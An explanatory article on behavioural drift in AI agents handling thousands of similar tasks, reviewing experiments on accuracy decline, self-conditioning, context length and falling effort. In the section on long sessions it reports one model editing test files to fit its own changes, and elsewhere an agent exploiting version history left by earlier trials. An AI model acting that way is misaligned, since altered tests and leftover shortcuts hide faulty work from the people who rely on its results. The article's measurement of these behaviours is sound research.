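# Behavioural drift in AI agents running thousands of near-identical tasks

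## What counts as drift in a long run of similar tasks?

Behavioural drift is a change in how an AI agent works that depends on how far it has got through a job, not on how difficult the current part is. It matters mainly in jobs made up of thousands of small, nearly identical tasks, where a person may check the first fifty answers and trust the rest.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent 10,000 support tickets to sort. Each ticket is a short message from a customer and needs one of twelve categories, an urgency level and a one-sentence reply. The agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search function or the ticket database. The software around the model is the *harness*. It feeds the model its tickets, runs the tools and controls which earlier text the model reads again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines evaluating an agent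 as evaluating the harness and the model together. Including the harness matters here because many of the possible causes of drift are in it.

Each ticket is an *item*, and the whole batch is the *run*. The *context* is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. It is measured in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its maximum length is the *context window*. A *session* is a stretch of work in which earlier messages and outputs stay available to the model. The same run might take one session or 10,000.

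### Four ways to run the job

The crudest layout puts many tickets into one prompt and asks for all the answers in one reply. According to the developer documentation page *Context windows*, Anthropic's current models can hold up to a million tokens of input and output combined, and can generate up to 128,000 in a single ordinary request. If a ticket takes 200 tokens and an answer takes 50, the output limit is reached first, at about 2,500 tickets, so the job needs at least four prompts. A language model generates one token at a time, and its earlier output becomes part of its input. When it answers ticket 2,000, its input includes its previous 1,999 answers.

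A more natural layout handles the tickets one after another in a single session, and each ticket and reply stays in the context when the next ticket arrives. If a ticket and its answer take 250 tokens, a million-token window is full after 4,000 tickets, so a plain session cannot finish this job. The window fills sooner if the model reasons at length, because many current models also keep their earlier reasoning in the context.

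An agent on a long run may work in one session with compaction or notes. *Compaction* replaces older context with a summary, usually written by the model, so the session can continue. A *reset* clears some or all of the accumulated context, files or memory. Anthropic's article on harnesses for long-running applications contrasts compaction with a full context reset, in which the harness empties the context window and starts a new agent from a structured handoff note. Compaction preserves continuity but doesn't give the agent a clean slate. A full reset does, but the next agent can continue the work only if the note contains enough information.

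The last layout is a *fresh call* for each ticket, containing the instructions and the current ticket but nothing from any earlier one. Commercial services exist for this, such as the one in Anthropic's *Batch processing*, which accepts up to 100,000 requests in a batch and handles each independently, possibly at the same time as others and in any order. A developer can also replace the single call with a small agent. OpenAI's *Subagents* documents an experimental tool for running many similar tasks in Codex, the company's coding agent. The tool reads a spreadsheet file and starts one worker agent per row.

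### Why drift needs a channel

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training fixed, and on the text in its context. The weights do not change during the run. Nor does the model keep a private diary. The interface to Anthropic's models is stateless by default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, so the developer sends the full conversation again with every request. When a model in a session appears to remember ticket 1, that is because ticket 1 is in the text it has just read. A fresh call for ticket 5,000 has no memory of ticket 1, and so the model cannot be tired or practised by then in any sense that affects its output. (There is an exception to watch for. Anthropic offers a test feature, message threads, that keeps the conversation on the server, so a short request is no proof of a fresh call.)

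So a claim of drift needs a channel through which a task's position in the run can affect the model. There are five channels to consider.

*Context* is the obvious one. It carries earlier tickets, earlier answers, tool results and sometimes earlier reasoning.

Files and memory last longer than the context. An agent might write a keyword script at ticket 40 to save work and still be using it at ticket 9,000, long after the conversation that explained it is gone. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) count conversation history, memory and files among the things that carry over in a persistent session.

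The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on. If the agent merges duplicate tickets or closes old ones, later items sit in a different queue from the first ones. Designers can choose whether such changes carry over between tasks. In one of the two test settings that Froger and colleagues built, a simulated phone keeps every change from task to task. In the other, the harness restores the code repository to the proper starting point before each task, while the conversation and the agent's home folder persist. Running tasks in separate sessions does not by itself stop earlier tasks from affecting later ones. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can link supposedly independent trials, and reports that in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous trials. Agents working in parallel can also interfere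 with each other, and OpenAI advises care when several of them edit code at once.

A *changing stream of items* can look like drift even when the agent hasn't changed. If the tickets are in date order and a billing fault occurred in the last week, the last 2,000 will come from angrier customers and be harder to classify. Accuracy will fall towards the end of the run, but the agent would have done just as badly on those tickets at the start. A test's design can also make later items harder. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave a model a 400-step ledger task in which it had to recognise records it had already seen. A record can't be repeated after a gap of 300 steps until at least step 300, so the repeats that required the longest recall all came late.

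Finally, the *model or serving system* may change. Requests to a retired model fail, so an operator whose model is retired halfway through a run must switch to another. A harness may also send a ticket to a second model when the first refuses it, an option that Anthropic documents. In either case, ticket 6,000 may be labelled by a different model from ticket 5,999. Unlike a changing stream, this is a real change in behaviour with position in the run, though nothing has accumulated.

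The layouts differ in which of these channels they leave open:

| Layout | Context | Files and memory | Environment | Stream of items | Model or serving system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many items in one prompt | Open within each prompt | Closed unless the model has tools | Closed unless the model has tools | Open | Open between prompts |
| One item after another in a session | Open | Open if the agent can save anything | Open if items share a system the agent can alter | Open | Open |
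| Session with compaction or notes | Open, through the summary and recent items | Open; notes are themselves such a channel | Open on the same condition | Open | Open |
| Fresh call for each item | Closed | Closed if no call can read what another saved | Open if calls alter a shared system | Open | Open |

Starting a fresh call for each ticket prevents earlier tickets from affecting later ones through the context, but the mix of tickets and the model version can still change during the run. An operator can control for these by shuffling the tickets and fixing the model version. If accuracy still differs between the first and last thousand tickets, and the calls share no files or database they can alter, the difference is chance. Some chance variation is certain because a model can give different answers to the same ticket. Drift is a change in the probabilities of those answers, so one odd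 answer at ticket 8,000 is weak evidence of it.

Some papers use the word more broadly. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines agent drift as a progressive degradation of behaviour, decision quality and coherence between agents over extended interactions. This definition includes only changes for the worse. But an agent that has got better at the company's odd category names by ticket 300 has also drifted in the sense that matters for measurement, because its answer to a given ticket depends on where the ticket stood in the queue.

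### Errors without drift

An agent with no drift gets each ticket right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of completing *n* tickets without an error is *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.999, that chance falls below one half at ticket 693, and is about 37% for 1,000 tickets and about one in 22,000 for the full 10,000.

The figure of 693 comes from the formula ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), which gives the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to *s*, where *p* is the accuracy at each step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives it by assuming that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error fails the whole task. The second assumption suits a running total, where one bad addition spoils every later figure. It suits a pile of tickets much less well, because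 a wrong label on ticket 12 doesn't affect ticket 13, and a run with ten errors in 10,000 is still 99.9% accurate. Still, an agent with a constant accuracy of 99.9% will typically fit the description "it was fine for 700 tickets and then it slipped", even though that sounds like fatigue.

The two cases differ in their *hazard*, *h*(*k*), which is the probability of an error at step *k* given no earlier error of that kind. The chance of completing *n* steps without an error is the product of 1 − *h*(*k*) over all steps up to *n*. If *h* is constant, this is *p*ⁿ again, with *p* = 1 − *h*. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compares a constant hazard to radioactive decay, where an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on how long it has lasted. With a constant hazard, an agent that has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work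 without an error has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, even though it is no worse on Tuesday.

Sinha and colleagues found that error rates do rise in some long runs, but the position of the first error is not enough to show this. If an agent has a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each ticket, nine runs in ten will have their first error between ticket 51 and about ticket 3,000, a range consistent with almost any explanation. The median first error falls at about ticket 693. A second agent, whose chance of error starts near zero and rises by roughly three in a million with each ticket, can have the same median, and up to that point the two look much alike. By ticket 10,000, the first agent has made about ten errors and still errs once in a thousand tickets, while the second has made about 144 and errs on nearly 3% of tickets.

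Repeating the run many times would help, since the second agent's first failures would cluster more tightly. But this works only if the runs are equally difficult, and pooled data usually mix easy and hard ones. Suppose half the runs have clean tickets and a hazard of 0.01%, half have messy tickets and a hazard of 1%, and neither hazard ever changes. The pooled hazard starts at about 0.5%. By ticket 500, nearly all the messy runs have had their first error and dropped out of the count, so the pooled hazard has fallen to about 0.02% and the agent appears to have improved enormously. In the same way, pooling can hide a hazard that is rising in every run.

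This has already caused trouble in the study of longer tasks. Ord originally suggested that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need, but withdrew the suggestion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to the success rates. The curve's shape parameter *k* is 1 when the failure rate, or hazard, is constant, below 1 when it falls and above 1 when it rises. Every model had a fitted *k* below 1. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao objects that the curve compares tasks of different lengths, which also differ in difficulty, so the fitted *k* is only a lower bound on the value within a task. Simulated data with a constant hazard in every task, and enough variety between tasks, gave a fitted *k* of 0.53. The objection looks right, and it means that a fitted *k* below 1 is compatible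 with a hazard that falls, stays flat or rises within a task.

Drift is easier to measure across tickets than in day-long projects because each ticket has its own answer to score. Serval calculates the hazard, which is the chance of a first error of a given kind if none has occurred yet. It does this for each slice of the run (steps 0 to 25, 25 to 50 and so on) instead of recording where the first failure fell. It is worth plotting the error rate as well, because the hazard excludes repeat errors. An agent whose mistakes multiply only after the first one would show a flat hazard and a rising error rate.

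### What can drift, and how to observe it

*Accuracy* is the share of items the agent gets right. When the task is to assign categories, a program can compare the agent's answer with a known one. In a live run most answers are unknown, so the operator can plant *sentinel items*, tickets whose correct label is already on file. In a *paired re-run*, the agent handles the same ticket once inside the session and once in a fresh call, which holds the item's difficulty constant. When the agent takes actions, the operator checks the state of the system afterwards. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which may contain a statement that a flight is booked, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

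*Effort* is how much work the agent puts into an item. Froger and colleagues measure it mainly by output tokens and secondarily by the number of turns, because a turn can be anywhere from tens to thousands of tokens long. Input tokens don't measure effort, because they grow with the session's history whatever the agent does. A fall in output tokens is ambiguous. The agent may have stopped checking the customer's order history, or it may no longer need to look up the refund policy because the policy is already in its context.

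*Tone* covers warmth, formality and wordiness in the replies. Length is easy to count, but warmth and formality are usually graded by a second model with a written rubric. One of Anthropic's sample criteria for a refund conversation is whether the agent "showed empathy for customer's frustration". Such graders can score the same reply differently each time and need calibration against human judgement. A grader that grades 10,000 replies in one session is also doing a long run of similar tasks and could drift along with the agent, so it should get each reply in a fresh call.

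*Adherence to instructions* is whether the agent still follows the opening prompt. For example, it should pick one of the twelve categories rather than invent a thirteenth, write one sentence rather than three, and look up the database before promising a refund. Code can check most of this from the output and the record of tool calls. Adherence needs a score separate from accuracy, because an agent can pick the right category but give it in the wrong format, or the reverse. Serval rescored everything component by component because its original scoring gave each line a single error label, chosen by a fixed order of priority. Once the model's running count had gone wrong, the label for that error hid any arithmetic mistake on the same line.

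Composite scores carry a similar risk. Rath proposes an index that combines twelve measures, including the variability of output length, the choice and order of tools, and how often a human has to step in. Rath's figures for how fast the index falls come from simulation, so they are not evidence about real agents. The measures are reasonable things to log, but the weighted total is less useful because changes in them can cancel out. If replies get shorter while labels get more accurate, the total can stay level even though both behaviours have changed.

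## Does accuracy fall over hundreds of simple repeated steps?

Accuracy falls in most controlled tests of repeated simple steps, and it falls fastest when each step needs a value from the step before. It falls much less when the steps are independent, which is closer to work like labelling tickets. Two experiments show this in detail. Both use artificial tasks and mostly small models, but the experimenters control the difficulty of each step and a program can check every answer.

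### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary in which 100 common five-letter words each stand for a whole number from −99 to 99. A turn is one message to the model and one reply. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. If *cabin* is 12 and *river* is −30, the correct replies are 12 and then −18. The prompt contains the numbers and each message gives the next word, so the model needs no outside knowledge or plan.

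They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), and Google's Gemma3 models, with 4 to 27 billion, on 100 runs each. In the main test the models did no *thinking*, the reasoning text that many current models write before they answer. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to fail that often. Failing that often within 15 turns implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn.

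Detecting drift requires looking at *turn accuracy*, because the timing of first mistakes can't show drift by itself. Turn accuracy measures only whether the model added the latest number correctly to the total it had previously reported. If the true total is 50 but the model has reported 40, and the next number is 5, then 45 counts as correct. Earlier mistakes therefore don't count against later turns, yet turn accuracy still fell as the runs went on. Models that had no trouble with 100 turns also declined in longer runs.

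A side experiment by Sinha and colleagues is more relevant to ticket sorting than their main one. They split the task into its parts and tested each alone. Models that only had to look up a number, or only had to add two numbers, stayed close to perfect over long runs. When models were given each number and had to keep a running total, accuracy fell slowly. It fell further when they had to do both the lookup and the running total. So accuracy fell mainly because the models had to carry a value forward while doing something else. Labelling separate tickets is more like the lookup test, though a dictionary lookup has one clear answer and a customer's complaint may fit two categories, which leaves more room for earlier labels to influence the choice.

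### Rewriting the history

Turn accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. In an ordinary run, both happen together. Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects by writing the model's past replies themselves, in the usual format but with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measuring accuracy at turn 100.

Even with a fully correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. Since that history contained no errors, the likely cause is its length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. This extra loss is *self-conditioning*, in which a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

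Model size helped with only one of these problems. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters and were run without thinking, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a history with no errors, but got steadily worse as the experimenters added errors to that history. A bigger model may be better at continuing whatever pattern its context contains, including a pattern of wrong answers.

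The effect of self-conditioning in a real run depends on how many errors are already in the agent's history. An agent that mislabels one ticket in a thousand still has a nearly clean history at ticket 5,000, so self-conditioning has little effect. An agent that mislabels one in ten is affected much more. Self-conditioning should therefore widen the gap between a good setup and a mediocre one as the run goes on, though nobody has measured this on tickets.

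The Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken its tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. The second is that the harness removed the thinking from earlier turns, so the context held less of the model's old work. The thinking text did not refer back to previous totals. A model that ignores its last total must recompute the sum from all the words it has received. These models could do so because the words were all still in the context, but an agent that has compacted its early items into a summary may not be able to.

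Asking a model to reason step by step in its visible reply did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when Sinha and colleagues gave them histories that included the reasoning. When the researchers left the old reasoning out of the history, the models stopped reasoning after a few turns, although the prompt still told them to. A run of short answers in the context was enough to cause this drift in effort.

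### Attempts to prevent it

The simplest remedy, a sliding window in which the harness keeps only the last few turns, worked best. Gemma3 12B sustained the task for longer with smaller windows. Earlier turns could be dropped because each step requires only the last total and the new word. Independent tickets don't require any previous turns, so each one can be handled in a fresh call.

Sinha and colleagues tested self-checking by telling the models to recheck the previous total at each turn before moving on. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled the context window early, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing. They often overthought the check and made arithmetic mistakes in it.

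Majority voting, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer wins, helped Gemma3 12B only slightly. Step-by-step reasoning did far better with the same total amount of generated text. One probable reason is that all the votes in a turn come from the same context, so an error in the history biases them all.

Giving the model several words per turn had no consistent effect either. For the same total number of additions, Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma3 12B did best with either very small or very large ones. An operator deciding whether to send tickets singly or in groups of twenty would have to test both on their own model.

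Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something similar appears in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping). These figures are rough because they judged from annotations whether an agent was repeating its earlier mistakes. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know a better move, so only the rewritten histories show that the errors themselves cause more errors.

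### A ledger with separate scores

In Serval's 400-step ledger task, each message holds a record with a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model must reply with one line containing a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, it must mark the record as a duplicate instead. The rules appear only at the start, and the model's replies stay in the context whether right or wrong. Serval used a compressed version of Qwen3-8B with thinking off, and ran 20 different sets of records on each of two machines, for a total of 8,000 steps per machine.

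Duplicate recognition got worse after step 200. On the first machine, the hazard of a first error rose from 0.0019 per step (7 errors in 3,713 steps, or about one in 530) to 0.011 (12 in 1,063, or about one in 90). The second machine's rates were similar, at 0.0016 and 0.011. The rate of all duplicate errors, not just the first in each run, was 8.9 times as high after step 200 as before it on the first machine (95% interval 5.2 to 22).

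The counter had no error in 8,000 steps on either machine. This is consistent with the running-sum result, because adding one to the number on the previous line is much easier than looking up a two-digit number and adding that. Local processing, which covers the code and the sum of the two numbers, also looked stable, with a hazard between 0.0037 and 0.0049 in every slice of the run on the first machine. However, the late error rate was 1.3 times the early one, with an interval from 0.82 to 2.3, so the data are compatible with either no change or a doubling.

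One of the two kinds of late duplicate error was a miss, where the model treated a repeated code as new. At gaps of 5 and 40 steps, which occur throughout the run, misses did not increase (7 in 120 before step 200, 4 in 100 after). Most of the late misses came from the long gaps that can only occur late, with 20 in 80 at a gap of 150 steps and 8 in 80 at 300. Oddly, the longer gap had fewer misses, which doesn't look like simple forgetting with distance.

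The other late errors were false alarms, where the model marked a new code as a duplicate. The model made 1 false alarm in 3,860 new records before step 200 and 39 in 3,740 after it. This is the clearest sign of drift in the experiment, because the task doesn't make late new records harder by requiring long-range recall. False alarms would also be the more damaging error in practice, since an agent that closes duplicate tickets would, at this rate, wrongly close about one new ticket in a hundred during the second half of the run.

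The cause is less clear. By step 300 the model has produced 300 replies, its context is about three times as long as at step 100, and it has stored far more codes that a new one could resemble. All three increase with every step, so the design can't separate the effects of time, length and the number of stored codes. A run with long filler messages and few codes would test length, and a run that reused a small set of codes would limit the number stored as the steps continued. Serval did not include either run. Local processing stayed stable in the same growing context, which is some evidence that length does not harm everything equally. If the number of stored codes is the cause, it should have little effect on an agent that only labels tickets.

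Self-conditioning might also contribute, because errors accumulate in the history. Serval checked this by counting steps only up to each run's first error of any kind. The rate of duplicates still rose after step 200, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on the first machine. Five errors are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the rate can rise without earlier mistakes.

### What broke the counter, and what repaired it

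Serval then added text before each record. The extra text appeared only with the current record and did not stay in the history. On the second machine, where these tests were most complete, the results over 400 steps were:

| Text added before each record | Runs | Runs with a counter error | Duplicate-recognition hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0.0039 |
| Irrelevant text | 20 | 20 | 0.0048 |
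| List of codes already seen | 20 | 20 | 0.0019 |
| The rules, repeated | 8 | 6 | 0.14 |

Adding irrelevant text, a mixture of operational prose and fake codes, broke the counter in all 20 runs on both machines, even though it made the whole prompt only 14% longer at step 100. Local processing showed no clear change, with an error rate on the second machine 0.75 times the usual one (interval 0.49 to 1.2).

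The list of codes was supposed to help, and it did reduce duplicate errors. Counting every error, the duplicate error rate fell to 0.23 times what it was without the list. But the counter failed sooner with the list than with the irrelevant text, at a median of step 18 rather than step 114. In a follow-up, Serval replaced the listed codes with ones that never appear in the ledger, and the counter failed about as early and as often, so the useful codes had not visibly protected it.

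The last row of the table shows that every run with repeated rules had a duplicate error within the first 25 steps, while no run without them did. This matters because repeating the rules is a natural response to worries about drift. There were only eight runs on one machine and four on the other, so the result is a reason to test repeated instructions before relying on them, but not yet a reason to avoid them.

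In another experiment, at around step 100, Serval changed the counter in one of the model's past lines to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number and never corrected it. When each later message began with the line "last valid counter = N", all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. The uncorrected runs would have scored perfectly on turn accuracy, because each new count was one more than the last. This problem differs from self-conditioning because one mistake persists without making further mistakes more likely.

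The reminder also prevented failures when irrelevant text appeared before every record. Over 200 steps with this text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when a reminder was added, and in 19 when neutral filler of the same length was added instead. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the true count for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again.

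Serval's reminder came from a test program that always had the right number. The harness can easily supply a count of tickets. A reminder such as "this customer has already had a refund" is harder to supply because it is only as accurate as the record behind it. A wrong reminder repeated at every step might do as much harm as a correct one does good, but Serval did not test that.

Larger Qwen3 models recognised duplicates better. After step 173, the hazard was 0.013 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.0016 for the 14-billion and 0.00046 for the 32-billion, though the last figure is based on two errors. However, the 32-billion model's counter failed in 2 of 20 runs, while the 8-billion and 14-billion models had no counter failures.

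### Dependent tool calls and newer models

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested a larger model on a less forgiving task, in which one wrong digit ruins the result. The model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had to calculate an MD5 digest, a 32-character code that a fixed procedure derives from a piece of text. The procedure takes 196 tool calls in 64 rounds. The tools do the arithmetic, but the model must carry four large numbers from call to call and put them in the right order each time.

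Through one provider, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct. If failures came at a constant rate, that would be about one per 400 calls. But another 71 runs through that provider produced no digest, and Pai and Xian exclude them. Some were aborted development runs, and others got stuck or stopped early. If all of them count as failures, the success rate drops to 20% and the failure rate rises to about one per 120 calls. Through a second provider, only two runs finished, both with a wrong digest. The result shows that the model can carry exact values across 196 calls, but not that it does so reliably.

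The runs succeeded only when the model's earlier reasoning stayed in the context. Moving the same reasoning into the visible reply didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Since identical words worked in one place and failed in the other, this suggests a format problem at least as much as a memory problem. An operator who sees an agent fail this early should check what the harness sends back to the model before blaming the length of the run. The Qwen3 thinking models did well with their old thinking removed, but they were tested on different tasks and had learned different formats in training.

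In seven failed long runs, the model skipped from round 39 to round 48, and no successful run did. The recipe has four blocks of 16 rounds, and the missing rounds are the second half of the third block. The error depends on position but doesn't look like gradual decline. A ticket run with a regular structure, such as groups of fifty, could have similar weak points, and an average over each thousand tickets would hide them.

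In another version, Pai and Xian replaced the arithmetic tools with fresh calls to the same model, sending each calculation to three calls and taking the majority answer. This removed nearly all the arithmetic slips, a much better result for voting than in the running-sum test. The improvement may be because the votes did not share a history of errors, or because the calls used thinking. Most of the remaining failures came from the agent that carried the numbers through the whole run.

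Writing down the full state at each step appears to help maintain accuracy over many steps. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a model trained to predict how a program's variables change from line to line. When the experimenters supplied the correct operation at every step, the model had the right final state 90% of the time after 128 steps, or about one error in 1,200 steps. In ordinary use, most of its failures came from choosing the wrong operation rather than from updating the state incorrectly.

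Tests on other recent models mostly put the whole job into one prompt. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models a written list of sums to work through. The smallest model had 1.5 billion parameters and the largest, Kimi-K2.5, had about a trillion. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. For models that showed their work, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. A constant error rate of about 4% per step would produce a similar fall, from 89% to about 26%, so these figures give no evidence of drift. They don't prove that the rate was constant either, because they average strong and weak models together.

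Agents can fail more often on longer tasks even if their accuracy at each step stays the same. *Beyond State Machines* (2026) tested agents on telecom network procedures, and every model eventually broke down as the number of consecutive tool calls grew. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 47% of runs on computer tasks with six dependent parts, and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 16%. Their average success rates per part were 88% and 74%, which multiplied over six parts give about 46% and 16%, close to the observed results. These averages don't show whether the agents did worse on later parts than they would have done on the same parts at the start.

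Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy text exactly. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, which a constant error rate would also produce. In a separate test with the length fixed at 1,000 symbols, accuracy also fell as more of the text was repetition, which is harder to explain by a constant error rate. Their explanation is that the models partly find their place by matching nearby text, so they can lose it when many passages look alike. Near-identical tickets in one long prompt also look alike, but the risk is probably smaller there because real tickets would normally have ID numbers to tell them apart, while the test used artificial strings built to be repetitive.

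Wrong answers in the context also reduced performance in *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026). Nam and colleagues placed incorrect answers in the conversation before asking Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve a problem. Performance dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Gemini had a limited allowance for thinking, so the immunity of the Qwen3 thinking models may not extend to every model that thinks. In smaller open models, the loss grew by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes went from one to five. However, the question was the same each time, so a model could fail just by copying the earlier wrong answer. A wrong label on one ticket doesn't provide a ready-made answer for the next, so the effect across a run of new items could be much weaker.

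## What changes when an agent does many ordinary tasks in one session?

In a long session, AI agents put much less work into each task and become less consistent, even when their average success rate hardly changes. The best evidence comes from Froger and colleagues, who ran the tasks from two existing benchmarks in fresh sessions and then in long ones. These were ordinary assistant and programming tasks, unlike the word sums and ledger lines of the earlier experiments. They were related but not near-identical, and no session contained more than 40 of them.

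### The same task with and without a history

GAIA2 tests personal assistants on a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. Froger and colleagues used 160 search tasks and 95 execution tasks, in which the agent has to change something on the phone, and put 4 to 20 tasks in each long session. They also used 420 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, with up to 40 per session. In each of these, the agent has to resolve a real issue from one of 11 software repositories. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro attempted each GAIA2 task five times and each programming task three times, both in fresh sessions and in long ones.

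This is a paired re-run of a whole benchmark, with each task as its own control. The instructions and the grader stay the same, so any difference beyond chance must come from something the session carried over. Froger and colleagues also ordered the GAIA2 tasks so that doing one correctly never makes a later one impossible, which required dropping 65 execution tasks.

The pairing measures all the effects of persistence together, though. Mistakes carry over on the simulated phone, so if the agent deletes the wrong contact in task 3, task 9 may fail because that contact is missing, even if the agent works exactly as it would have in a fresh session. That can't happen in the programming sessions, where the harness restores the repository before each issue.

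### Average success and repeatable success

| Tasks | Model | Average success, fresh → long session | Solved on every attempt, fresh → long session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 search | Opus 4.6 | 87.6% → 86.2% | 70.0% → 68.8% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 90.2% → 92.1% | 76.2% → 81.2% |
| | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3% → 76.0% | 58.8% → 42.5% |
| GAIA2 execution | Opus 4.6 | 83.2% → 80.2% | 67.4% → 61.1% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 70.9% → 68.2% | 47.4% → 33.7% |
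| | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 70.1% → 63.8% | 38.9% → 30.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | 51.0% → 50.2% | 44.0% → 40.0% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 53.8% → 53.6% | 44.5% → 36.9% |
| | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% → 44.3% | 41.2% → 30.5% |

Across the three sets of tasks, Opus 4.6 lost an average of 1.7 percentage points in long sessions, GPT-5.4 lost 0.3, which is close to no change, and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9. DeepSeek's loss is clear on search (5.3 points, give or take 3.8) and on programming (6.1, give or take 2.7), but on execution the margin of error is larger than the loss. In fresh sessions, all three models scored within four points of each other on the programming tasks, so those scores were of little use in predicting DeepSeek's larger loss.

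Consistency fell more than average scores did. The share of tasks that a model solved on every attempt fell in every row but one of the nine, the exception being GPT-5.4 on search. On execution, the number of tasks GPT-5.4 solved every time fell from 45 of 95 to 32, while its average dropped by less than three points.

Suppose, for example, that an agent sorts two tickets three times each in fresh sessions and three times each in long sessions. In the fresh sessions, it gets the first ticket right every time and the second ticket right once. In the long sessions, it gets each ticket right twice. Its score is four out of six in both cases, and it still gets each ticket right at least once, but in the long sessions it no longer gets either ticket right every time.

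Models similarly became inconsistent on benchmark tasks they had solved reliably. The share of tasks solved at least once moved by no more than 2.6 points in any row, so a long session rarely made a task unsolvable. Froger and colleagues give no margins of error for the consistency figures. If consistency were equally likely to rise or fall in each row, it would fall in at least eight of nine rows about 2% of the time, but the rows share models and tasks, so they aren't nine independent tests.

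### Less work on each task

All three models wrote 20 to 60% fewer output tokens per task in long sessions. On the programming tasks, Opus 4.6 went from 14,600 tokens to 7,900, GPT-5.4 from 31,300 to 25,100, and DeepSeek v4 Pro from 31,100 to 12,600.

Some of these changes are what a sensible programmer would make. An agent that has already worked on ten issues in a repository has less need to explore it, and the models opened 24 to 32% fewer source files and made their first edit sooner. They did not obviously test less. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro spent a larger share of their turns on tests, which works out to roughly two test turns per task in both kinds of session. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost almost no accuracy on these tasks.

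DeepSeek v4 Pro made the largest cut and did lose accuracy. It committed early to broad edits, then changed existing test files to fit them. It made 542 of these test-file edits in long sessions, compared with 56 in fresh ones. Changing a test is sometimes right, but it can also remove evidence that the new code is wrong.

On GAIA2, the drop in effort began with the second task. The 200,000-token context window was far from full, and the harness never had to summarise the conversation in any GAIA2 session with a window of that size. It did trim old tool results about ten times as often in long sessions, so the history was not fully intact. Froger and colleagues also found no clear link between a GAIA2 task's position in the session and the change in its success rate. The change looks more like an abrupt shift near the start than a gradual one.

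If an agent became less careful at ticket 2 in a run of 10,000, comparing the first thousand tickets with the last thousand would not reveal the change, because both groups would look the same. Paired re-runs of some tickets would reveal it.

Reuse of earlier work can't be the whole explanation, because models also think less when the earlier task is of no use to them. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems both alone and as the second question in a conversation, after a separate one. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the models wrote 58 to 74% fewer reasoning tokens when the problem came second, and their accuracy fell by 0.9 to 8.4 points. The effect was weaker on olympiad mathematics, where one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, reasoned slightly more.

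Most of the lost reasoning was the model checking its answers. On easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B used about 5% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer when an earlier problem was in the conversation, but 21% fewer after that answer. In another test, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write the ending again. The model stopped reasoning within that span 21% of the time with no extra text in the context and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, even though the reasoning before the cut was identical.

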